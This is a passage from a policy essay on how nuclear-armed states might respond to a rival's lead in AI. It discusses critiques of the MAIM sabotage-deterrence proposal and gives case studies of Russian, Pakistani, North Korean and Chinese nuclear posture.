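MAIM would nevertheless give a lagging state an alternative to launch on warning or automated launch. If a few lines of malicious code could set the rival's project back by a year, the lagging state's leaders would have less reason to fear losing their missiles. This option helps only states with good hackers and spies, and a state that lags badly in AI may also struggle to keep up in cyber operations.

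### Four objections to deterrence by sabotage

Individual researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) criticised the proposal, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, Delaney collects the arguments from this exchange and adds some new ones. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but points out that Russia may have more reason to sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

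**Could a rival detect the project in time?** Hendrycks and colleagues think that an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. But China's leaders could be caught by surprise even if their spies report accurately. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. China's time to respond also depends on the pace of progress. A sudden leap would leave it no time, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney expects something in between, lasting months or years, which would probably give China time to respond.

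Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on one large site. As developers learn to spread training across many locations, a rival will have no obvious building to watch or attack. Sabotage might therefore slow dangerous AI for a while without stopping it. A rival could also mistake an ordinary data centre for the one running the most advanced system, especially if the leading state had begun to hide its work.

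Under MAIM, secrecy provokes rivals, just as defending cities does in Jervis's account of nuclear weapons. One policy Delaney lists for supporters of MAIM is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and sabotage it without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their model weights from terrorists, and protection that strong would probably hinder a foreign intelligence service too.

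AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event, so it is hard to say when a lagging state should act. Delaney describes how the leading state could add computing power in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a crisis. One proposed threshold is the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues think the role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this. If so, developers have crossed that threshold gradually, and there was no particular day on which a rival should have acted.

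Delaney raises the counter-argument that vague threats can still deter. NATO has no clear threshold for shooting down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so. A state could also reveal its limits as it escalated, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

Covert sabotage works badly as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues like that a damaged training run can pass for an accident, because this limits the diplomatic fallout. But they also say that each side must know the other is ready to attack. If engineers blame the damage on a software bug, they have received no warning, and the project will carry on.

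Rivals may doubt a state's threat to go to war over AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

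Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through, so the United States might wrongly think China was bluffing. Cyberattacks are common enough to be a believable threat, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside normal behaviour. Norms can change, though, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

The leading state could try to remove its rival's reason to threaten nuclear escalation by promising not to use its AI advantage against the rival. Delaney suggests that the leading state might train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement AI without that rule. The leading state might not want to accept such a strict limit, and the rival would need a way to confirm that the AI had the rule.

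Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise what seems to me the most serious objection to MAIM, which is that the milder forms of sabotage on which the rest of it depends may not work. A large state-backed project could use many copies of its own AI to find and fix security flaws, and better surveillance could expose disloyal employees. Cyberattacks have seldom done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between states that are good at them. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, the lagging state could maintain deterrence only by threatening to fire missiles at data centres.

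Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want states to develop more kinds of cyberattack so that they don't have to resort to missiles, and to put data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a conventional long-range missile heading for a remote data centre would look on early-warning sensors much like one carrying a nuclear warhead, and the country under attack would have minutes to decide which it was.

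Delaney's own list of possible attacks also goes further than the published ladder, adding the assassination of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from a few high-altitude explosions could damage power grids and electronics across the country and might set AI back by years, and American defences probably couldn't intercept every missile. Delaney thinks the more extreme attacks are much less likely, but the nuclear ones are the clearest case in this literature of a lagging state using nuclear weapons first because of a rival's AI. The state could carry them out without first changing its nuclear posture.

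### How likely the sequence is

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70 per cent).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

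Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent, but they are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent.

The same figures give a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage to American AI and the United States does not back down. This outcome need not lead to nuclear war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected sites. But it is two-thirds as likely as deterrence working the way Hendrycks and colleagues hope.

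Delaney doubts the first claim mainly because even early ASI would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, possibly leaving dozens of warheads ready to fire. This is close to Fearon's view that AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have much less reason to attack.

Even someone who accepted all of Delaney's figures might not want MAIM. If it fails, it could lead to nuclear war. If it succeeds, the United States and China have longer to make AI safe but must share power. Without it, the United States might reach ASI alone, with less time to make it safe. Which risk seems worth taking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard ASI is to control, and how much one minds sharing power with China.

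### Racing, deterring or waiting for clarity

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare MAIM with the race it is supposed to prevent. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the value of both racing to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

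They question whether the lead would be large enough to confer that advantage. A state with AI at a notional level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival could stay close by stealing the leader's models. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would keep out a determined major power. Theft would also make a preventive attack less attractive, since a state that can copy its rival's AI has less need to bomb it.

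With the new numbers, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The case for restraint therefore also requires that a state can influence its rival by holding back. Suppose that racing makes the rival certain to race, while restraint leads the rival to hold back with probability *q*. Racing is then worth 1 and restraint is worth 3*q*, so restraint is better if *q* is above 1/3.

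Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether a race or deterrence carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. A race leaves less time to calm crises or negotiate agreements, and it gives the losing state a motive for preventive war. Deterrence slows the race but requires each side to threaten attacks that could escalate, and it fails if one important decision-maker doesn't understand the threat. Their uncertainty seems reasonable, as neither argument has much evidence behind it.

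Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of racing in 2026, but this is not independent support, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the paper's three authors. The paper also describes a more familiar route to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the stakes in the existing dispute over the island. Delaney suggests that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Such an attack may be more plausible during a war that began for other reasons than as a sudden decision in peacetime.

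In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps challenges the argument against racing. Her essay, subtitled "How accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability", treats slow, ambiguous progress as more dangerous than rapid progress. This fits the earlier point that rivals may assume the worst about AI they cannot assess, since they would spend less time guessing if AGI arrived quickly.

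Clear information about a rival's AI would calm a lagging state only if it showed that the state's nuclear forces were safe. A government might relax if it learned that its rival's AI could not find its submarines, but if it learned that the rival was months away from disarming it, it would have a stronger reason to strike than when it was guessing. Rendall and colleagues likewise think preventive war is most likely when an intelligence explosion is evident. Faster progress would also leave less time to agree on inspections, which might be a safer way to provide this information.

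### The proposal to consider strikes on Chinese data centres

In most of these scenarios, the United States leads and China or Russia considers an attack. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) instead examines what would happen if the United States fell behind.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a report's discussion of what a "laggard state" could do to a rival's AGI. The state could sabotage the systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the report, missile and bomb attacks are the most dangerous option and carry the greatest risk of escalation. At an online event, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify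 such measures.

Press accounts made the proposal sound more definite. Wilkins wrote that the report assumed AGI was inevitable, although its summary says it makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented sabotage as something the United States should do, where Wilkins had written "could". The report's warning about escalation suggests that Stokes was setting out options and preparations, not urging an attack. TechRadar also mentions that Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centres, but Iran has no nuclear weapons, and a strike on China would risk nuclear retaliation.

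*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the idea a "dangerous delusion". It compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stressed that both countries are nuclear powers. It also linked the report closely to official policy, citing Stokes's time in the White House and the government careers of the think tank's founders. It warned that some of the report's ideas might later reach officials.

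The commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, because it is not a government statement. But it shows how easily the security dilemma can start. An American analyst discussed what the United States might do if it fell behind, and a Chinese state-controlled newspaper treated the discussion as a sign of hostile intent.

Beijing shows little sign of planning anything similar. A War on the Rocks article on Chinese attitudes to AGI finds little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures, which counts against Delaney's first claim. But the article also explains that the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible source of political instability, which discourages Chinese technologists from promoting it, and that China might be pursuing AGI covertly. The government might also keep quiet about any fear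 of an American breakthrough.

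## Case studies: Russia, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have each faced opponents with stronger conventional forces, better missile defences or plans to kill their leaders. Most of their responses predate modern AI, and no government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival whose AI was about to disarm it. These cases therefore show how nuclear-armed states respond to military inferiority in general.

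### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders had little reason to fear losing a conventional war in Europe. Their armies outnumbered NATO's, and in 1982 they pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. They worried more about a sudden attack on Moscow. The United States was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed the missiles could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. If the leaders died before giving an order, the surviving Soviet missiles might never be launched.

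Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which entered service around 1985, so that an order would still go out. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear communications, and Bruce Blair, an American analyst who described the system publicly in 1993. In outline, it works like this:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on, which gives permission in advance for a launch.
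2. Sensors look for the flashes, ground shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions on home territory.
3. If the sensors register explosions, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links still work, nothing happens, because someone in authority is presumably alive.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

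Accounts differ mainly on the fourth step. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would trigger missile launches automatically. *the dead hand* (2009), a post by a writer on doomsday weapons, also describes a system centred on a computer, which monitors for an attack once the leaders have activated the system and released part of the launch codes. But Yarynich maintained that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

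If Yarynich was right, Perimeter is an unusual form of pre-delegation, in which machines determine when the officers gain the authority to launch and the officers decide whether to use it. If he was wrong, it is an automated launch system. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the officers would be underground and out of contact, with little basis for doubting instruments that indicated nuclear weapons had hit their country.

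It is also unclear what Perimeter does today. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that it was on combat duty. In 2020 Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", The Moscow Times reported, but he could have meant many systems other than Perimeter. Neither remark is evidence that Russia has added AI to Perimeter, which ran on 1980s electronics.

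Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning had to choose between launching at once and perhaps never launching. A leader who had Perimeter could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved real. This is the strongest historical argument that automation can let a vulnerable state be more patient. The argument depends on the sensors not mistaking something else for a nuclear attack, and on the leaders switching the system off afterwards.

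The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack on the leadership. Perimeter is also poor evidence for the second half of the security dilemma, because the United States could not respond to a countermeasure it did not know about.

### Launch on warning and the 1995 alert

Russia kept the option to launch on warning after the Cold War, and Perimeter did not replace it. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like it might be a missile from an American submarine. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the command network set off alarms on three briefcases, carried for President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men followed the rocket on their terminals during an emergency conference, while Russian nuclear forces received a signal to raise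 their readiness. The alert ended after about eight minutes.

This false alarm occurred in a state whose conventional forces were collapsing, a condition under which the theory would predict loose control. The decision nevertheless stayed with the president and his two senior military advisers, though central control gave them no more time to make it.

*Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) explains why false warnings are harder to guard against than a rogue officer or a broken component. Engineers can design a command system to recognise an unauthorised launch attempt because it differs from a normal launch. But after a false warning, everyone follows the same procedure as in a real attack, and every part of the system works as intended.

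Podvig also gives a reason to doubt that vulnerability forced Russia to keep this option. Russia could have made its missiles less vulnerable by putting fewer warheads on each silo-based missile, making each silo a less valuable target, or by moving more warheads to submarines and sending the submarines on patrol more often. The Russian military had already discussed and rejected most of these measures. It disliked limits on multiple-warhead missiles so much that the chance to escape them helped persuade it to accept America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

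Russia's vulnerability was therefore partly its own choice. Its military preferred familiar land-based forces that depended on a quick launch to less familiar ones that didn't. Horowitz's hypothesis links low confidence in second-strike forces to risky automation, but it doesn't explain why a state might reject safer remedies before turning to automation.

Podvig also concludes that upgrading Russia's early-warning system would be more likely to raise the chance of an accidental launch than to lower it. One possible reason is that leaders wait for more evidence when they distrust their sensors, and would be readier to act on new ones that seemed reliable. A lagging state that used AI to reduce false alarms might then be more likely to launch in response to those that remained. Podvig was writing two decades ago about older technology, and Russia has never disclosed how far it relies on launch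 on warning, so nobody outside the government can say how large this effect would be.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia feared that American interceptors might eventually stop the Russian missiles that survived a first strike. In *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, the Russian state news agency TASS traces the Burevestnik cruise missile to that withdrawal. In *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice gives a similar origin for the Poseidon underwater drone, an idea that Soviet scientists had explored in the 1950s and dropped because they couldn't fit a reactor into the drone.

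Burevestnik and Poseidon each use a small nuclear reactor to travel very long distances and avoid defences designed to stop ballistic missiles. Burevestnik flies low on an unpredictable path. Poseidon, about 20 metres long, would carry a nuclear warhead underwater to an enemy coast. According to Slovenske novice, Russia plans to have 30 Poseidons and four submarines to carry them.

Neither weapon was fully in service by autumn 2026. In May, Putin said that work on both was "in the final stage", according to TASS. Their test records differ:

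- **Burevestnik.** Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, reported a flight of 14,000 km in about 15 hours in October 2025. Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, as the Ukrainian news site Focus.ua's *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника* reports. An explosion during earlier testing, in 2019, killed five specialists from Russia's nuclear agency. In August 2026 both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missile tests, were at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) thought that this might mean another test was coming.
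- **Poseidon.** Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. A year later the test programme was still running, according to 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The submarine Khabarovsk, which will carry the weapon, began sea trials in August 2026 and may join the navy within a year or two. Russian experts expected the first patrols before 2030.

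These weapons would be of little use in a disarming first strike. Burevestnik's reported flight implies an average speed of about 930 km/h, roughly that of an airliner. Even at its claimed top speed of 110 to 130 km/h, Poseidon would take more than three days to travel 10,000 km, while a long-range ballistic missile takes about half an hour. An enemy would have time to launch its silo-based missiles long before either weapon arrived. Both are defensive in Jervis's sense, because their main use is to retaliate against cities. They do not require Russia to fire sooner, and a Russian leader who trusted them would have less need for launch on warning.

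Russia also doesn't yet seem to need weapons such as Poseidon, because it has more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads, far more than America's 44 interceptors could stop. Poseidon makes more sense as insurance against future missile defences, or as a means of intimidation. William Alberque, a military analyst quoted by Slovenske novice, thinks Russia designed it mainly for retaliation but uses it to pressure the West.

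The main worry about automation concerns Poseidon. One Russian expert quoted by 凤凰网 says it could lie still in the ocean and attack when it received a signal. It would have no crew to question a mistaken order or notice that a crisis had ended. If a person sent the signal, the launch would not be automated, but the last people who could refuse the order would have been removed. The limits of underwater communication would also make the weapon hard to recall.

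Russia's rivals have reacted, although it is difficult to separate their reactions from everything else they were doing. The day after Putin announced the Poseidon test, President Trump said he had ordered American nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Kremlin replied that its tests had not been nuclear explosions, and Putin soon told officials to draw up proposals for possible nuclear tests. Within about a week, tests of two retaliatory weapons had led both governments to discuss resuming explosive tests. Earlier in 2025, Trump had also launched Golden Dome, a missile defense program that would cover attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, which gave Russia's original fear a firmer basis than it had when Russia began work on these weapons.

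A rival doesn't have to match every new weapon. Richard Connolly of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Slovenske novice that spending billions on defences against Poseidon would make little sense, because Russia would use it only once a general nuclear war was under way.

### Russian doctrine and the fear of lagging in AI

Conventional weakness affected Russia's declared nuclear policy more directly. In 1993, after the Soviet army broke up, Russia dropped the Soviet pledge of no first use. Its 2000 doctrine allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional attack in situations critical to national security. A 2010 revision narrowed this to attacks that threatened the state's existence. The November 2024 version, issued during the war in Ukraine, widened the conditions to cover conventional attacks that critically threaten the sovereignty or territorial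 integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

The 2024 version also lists, as a condition for nuclear use, reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Cheap autonomous drones are one way a state with better AI might attack in large numbers. Russia also kept an earlier condition, which covers attacks on important sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. Ukraine's drone attacks on bomber bases and a radar arguably came close to meeting that condition, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that the declared threshold may be lower than the real one. A government has a reason to declare a lower threshold, because it gains from making its enemies uncertain.

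Zatsepina emphasises this ambiguity. She quotes the 2024 document on keeping an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation, and describes a Russian approach to deterrence that combines nuclear threats, conventional missiles, cyber operations and attempts to influence what an opponent believes. Russian military theorists call the last of these reflexive control, which means shaping an opponent's information so that it chooses what Russia wants. If a rival relied on AI to interpret Russian behaviour, Russia could feed misleading information to the AI as well, possibly with results that neither side intended.

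Russia's smaller nuclear weapons show how such ambiguity can affect a rival. American officials suspected that Russia saw a gap between its many low-yield weapons and the few that the United States could use in a regional war. In 2018 the Pentagon proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles to correct any such impression, and the US Navy later deployed it. The analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, argue that Russia expected the United States to hold back because its interests in a regional war would be limited and far from home, and that Russian strategy had never relied on a gap in yields. If they are right, the United States deployed the warhead partly because it misunderstood why Russia had low-yield weapons.

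According to Zatsepina, Russian officials present Western military AI as a direct threat and stress the need to catch up. The analyst Samuel Bendett finds that Russia already fears lagging behind the United States and China. In 2021 Putin called for AI in decision support systems for commanders at all levels. That year, experts at a Defence Ministry research centre recommended using AI to analyse the situation when leaders were considering using strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final decision.

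That recommendation is the clearest published Russian link between AI and nuclear decisions, but it is about advice to leaders. Zatsepina finds that Russian political and military figures broadly agree that people should keep full control, but still debate automating parts of early warning and command. Russia was more willing to threaten first use when its conventional forces were weak, and fear of decapitation led to Perimeter. Fear of lagging in AI has so far led to speeches, a national AI strategy and research, but no publicly known change in who may launch nuclear weapons.

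### Pakistan's short-range weapons

After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India's army needed about three weeks to move its main forces to the border with Pakistan. By then Pakistan had prepared its defences and foreign governments were urging restraint. In 2004 Indian officers announced a faster plan, known as Cold Start. Smaller battle groups would enter Pakistan within days, seize shallow strips of territory and stop before Pakistan had a convincing reason to use nuclear weapons.

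Pakistan responded by extending its nuclear threat to small invasions. In April 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a truck-mounted missile with a range of about 60 km, short enough to use against Indian troops on Pakistani soil or just across the border. Officials later described their policy as "full spectrum deterrence", meant to deter limited attacks as well as all-out war. In 2017 the army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, said that the Nasr had poured cold water on Cold Start. Governments rarely link a nuclear weapon so openly to one enemy plan.

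Pakistan took India's Cold Start plan seriously before India had shown it could carry the plan out. In a leaked 2010 cable, Timothy Roemer, the American ambassador in New Delhi, called the plan a mixture of myth and reality and doubted that India would put it fully into practice. Indian leaders generally avoided endorsing it, and no army chief publicly acknowledged it until 2017. A state that lags in AI could react the same way to a rival's announcement about AI-guided drones, years before the drones worked.

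Short-range nuclear weapons put pressure on Pakistan to authorize field officers in advance to launch them, because Indian troops might overrun a launcher or cut its communications before permission arrived. Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal, keeps control of every weapon, including the short-range Nasr missile. Outsiders can't confirm how that would work in a war, but the officials' claim is still evidence against assuming that a state that threatens early use will also delegate launch authority.

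India did not accept that the Nasr had taken away its options. In 2013 Shyam Saran, chair of an Indian government advisory board on security, said that India would answer any nuclear attack with massive retaliation, even if the weapon was small and hit only Indian troops. In 2019 Narang and Christopher Clary argued that India was acquiring sensors and accurate missiles that might let it attack Pakistan's longer-range nuclear forces first. If India did intend this, Pakistan's attempt to offset its weaker conventional forces had helped to make its nuclear forces less secure.

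### The May 2025 conflict

A conflict between the two countries in 2025 tested some of these expectations. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two sides then attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

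India relied on stand-off weapons and did not send battle groups across the border, so there was no invading army for the Nasr to deter. Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, then said that none was scheduled. Whatever the reason for the announcement, foreign governments could take it as a nuclear signal, one that did not require Pakistan to move a warhead.

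The conflict weakens the simplest version of the claim that conventional inferiority leads to early nuclear use. India hit air bases in Pakistan, which has an asymmetric escalation posture, and suffered no nuclear response. Pakistan could hit back with its air force and conventional missiles instead. Its friendship with China also helped. Pakistan flew Chinese fighters, and a senior Indian general later accused China of passing it live intelligence, though Pakistan's army chief denied receiving outside support. This fits the earlier point that a lagging state may rely on a stronger friend before it changes its nuclear plans.

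The main change Pakistan announced to its forces afterwards was also conventional. In August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate conventional missiles. These could let Pakistan retaliate without using nuclear weapons, though India might mistake them for nuclear missiles. In November a constitutional amendment concentrated control at the top rather than delegating it to launcher crews. It gave the army chief command of all the armed forces and created a separate commander for strategic forces, drawn from the army.

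Pakistani officials have linked the conflict to AI. At a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Asif complained that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast, nuclear-capable missiles against another. He warned that AI could lower the threshold for war and leave leaders less time to decide. Pakistan has also campaigned since 2013 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which is understandable because it expects India, its larger neighbour, to have more of them. It has not announced any change to its nuclear posture in response to Indian AI.

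### The chain from the United States to Pakistan

Analysts often describe a chain in which China changes its forces in response to American capabilities, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. The evidence for these links is uneven, and there is much less of it for AI than for older weapons.

| Link | Nuclear and conventional forces | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **United States to China** | Documented. Chinese officials openly object to American missile defences and say they endanger China's deterrent. | Partly documented. Chinese technical journals study American military AI, and China pursues similar systems. |
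| **China to India** | Documented for the decision to test. India's prime minister cited China in a letter to President Clinton after the 1998 nuclear tests. | Not documented as a nuclear response. |
| **India to Pakistan** | Well documented. Pakistan tied the Nasr to Indian war plans and a multiple-warhead missile to regional missile defence. | Documented as a complaint, not as a change in nuclear posture. |

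The entries on Chinese and Indian AI draw on *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey of official and technical publications. Saalman finds signs that India uses AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles, but Indian official releases mostly discuss uncrewed systems for border security, counter-terrorism and conventional warfare. India could be responding to China without admitting it, but the published record does not establish this. Pakistan, commercial opportunities and India's own military reforms are also reasons for it to develop AI.

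To show that a change in American forces led to one in Pakistan, one would have to trace a particular American system to a Chinese change, an Indian response to that change, and a Pakistani response to India's. Documenting the three links separately would not be enough. The best-documented Pakistani decision doesn't fit this chain, because it responded to Cold Start, an Indian doctrine that grew out of India's frustration with Pakistan in 2002, not out of anything China had done. The chain is a reasonable warning about possible side effects, but the evidence does not establish that it has happened.

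### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea comes closest to declaring an automated launch policy. Under a 2013 law, only the supreme commander could order nuclear use. A law of September 2022 kept Kim Jong Un in command but added that if an attack endangered the command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law also permits nuclear use if an attack on the leadership or nuclear command, even a conventional one, appears imminent.

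The threat Kim perceives is unusually explicit. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but its military has developed a "three-axis" strategy of conventional strikes and defence. The first axis, Kill Chain, would destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack seemed imminent. The second, a missile defence system, would intercept any missiles that North Korea still managed to launch. The third, which Seoul announced after a North Korean nuclear test in 2016, would retaliate against North Korea's leaders and their command posts. South Korea set up a special forces unit for such missions in 2017.

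Each side now has a reason to act before the other. Kill Chain calls for South Korea to strike first if its officers believe that Kim is about to launch, and North Korean law lets Kim use nuclear weapons first if he believes that they are about to strike. The law may discourage an attack on Kim, because killing him would no longer be sure to prevent a launch. But it could also turn a conventional strike on a communications centre into nuclear war, even if the attacker did not intend to kill him.

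Under the law, "automatically" could describe a launch by people or by a machine. Kim could have given officers sealed orders to fire if they lost contact with him, a form of conditional pre-delegation. A machine would need sensors that could distinguish an attack on the leadership from an accident or a power cut, and North Korea has no known early-warning satellites. The law might also be largely a bluff. Outsiders could not tell which of the three was true until someone attacked the leadership.

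North Korea has rehearsed nuclear command in military exercises and says it has a unified management system called "nuclear trigger". This suggests that Kim wants a working chain of command under his own authority. If he distrusts his officers as other autocrats do, he may have delegated less than the law implies. Even a system that kept him in charge in peacetime could be dangerous if it loosened control as soon as he disappeared. "Dangerous by Design", Shawn Rostker's chapter in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), covers North Korean command.

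South Korea did not abandon its plans after North Korea's 2022 law. Its defence ministry warned that a North Korean attempt to use nuclear weapons would put the regime on a path to self-destruction, and a month later the American Nuclear Posture Review said that Kim's regime could not use nuclear weapons and survive. In 2024 South Korea created a strategic command to direct its three-axis forces, and it has launched reconnaissance satellites to watch North Korean missile sites more often. The two Koreas had begun their measures before the law, so it was one step in a competition already under way.

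Most evidence on North Korean AI concerns conventional weapons. In 2025 state media reported that Kim had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and called for faster development of the technology. These reports show that North Korea is interested in AI and wants to appear advanced, but not that AI has any role in carrying out the 2022 law. The law would probably be easier to implement with radios, prearranged orders and officers too frightened to disobey.

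### Inferiority and posture compared

These three states are a biased sample. Analysts study them because their nuclear policies are alarming, and a comparison that leaves out states with more restrained policies will exaggerate the effect of inferiority. China was far weaker than the United States for decades and still relied on assured retaliation with a small arsenal. India has kept a no-first-use policy despite its concerns about a stronger China. Narang's theory can explain these differences through patrons, geography and civilian control, but the two cases also show that a sense of inferiority is not enough to produce a riskier posture.

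The changes within each state are somewhat better evidence. The Soviet Union had strong conventional forces when it built Perimeter, but Russia had weak ones when it dropped its pledge of no first use. This suggests that fear of decapitation and fear of conventional defeat are separate causes with different effects. Pakistan responded to the conventional threat by developing short-range nuclear weapons, while its officials continued to claim central control. North Korea faced both threats, and its nuclear law provides for both early use and retaliation after decapitation.

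Governments also changed their declared rules much faster than their weapons. North Korea could adopt its law in a day, whereas Russia was still testing Burevestnik more than 20 years after the event that prompted it. A declared rule is easier to reverse than a weapons programme, and it may be a better guide to what the state wants its rival to believe than to what its officers would do.

AI could make these responses more likely if it produced the same fears. Indian drones that could destroy Pakistan's air force in a day would revive the problem that led to the Nasr, and South Korean software that could locate Kim would make his 2022 law more relevant. But a rival's AI would be harder to assess than Indian tanks, whose location Pakistani planners could study, or a Pershing missile, whose flight time Soviet planners could estimate.

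## What Chinese military writings and forces show

China has published more about its worries over a rival's AI than any other nuclear-armed state. It is also one of the two leading AI powers, and it counts as a lagging state only because many of its researchers believe the United States is ahead in the areas that matter most.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying military AI on a large scale. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for command, surveillance and targeting technology. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (The Japan Times, 2025) describes a Chinese military vehicle that uses an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can autonomously support combat units at 50 km/h. Yuan (2026) judged in the May policy brief *China and AI-Military Integration* that China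 had not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but was rapidly narrowing the gap.

Chinese strategists hope to use a change of technology to pass a rival that leads in the old one, which they call "overtaking on the curve". With that hope, China can respond to a lag by investing in AI, an option that North Korea barely has. China is also seeking some of the abilities it fears. Yuan cites a study that found China had already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, and that it eventually aims to track American submarines worldwide.

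### The New York Times review

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Chinese researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, so that too few would survive to retaliate.

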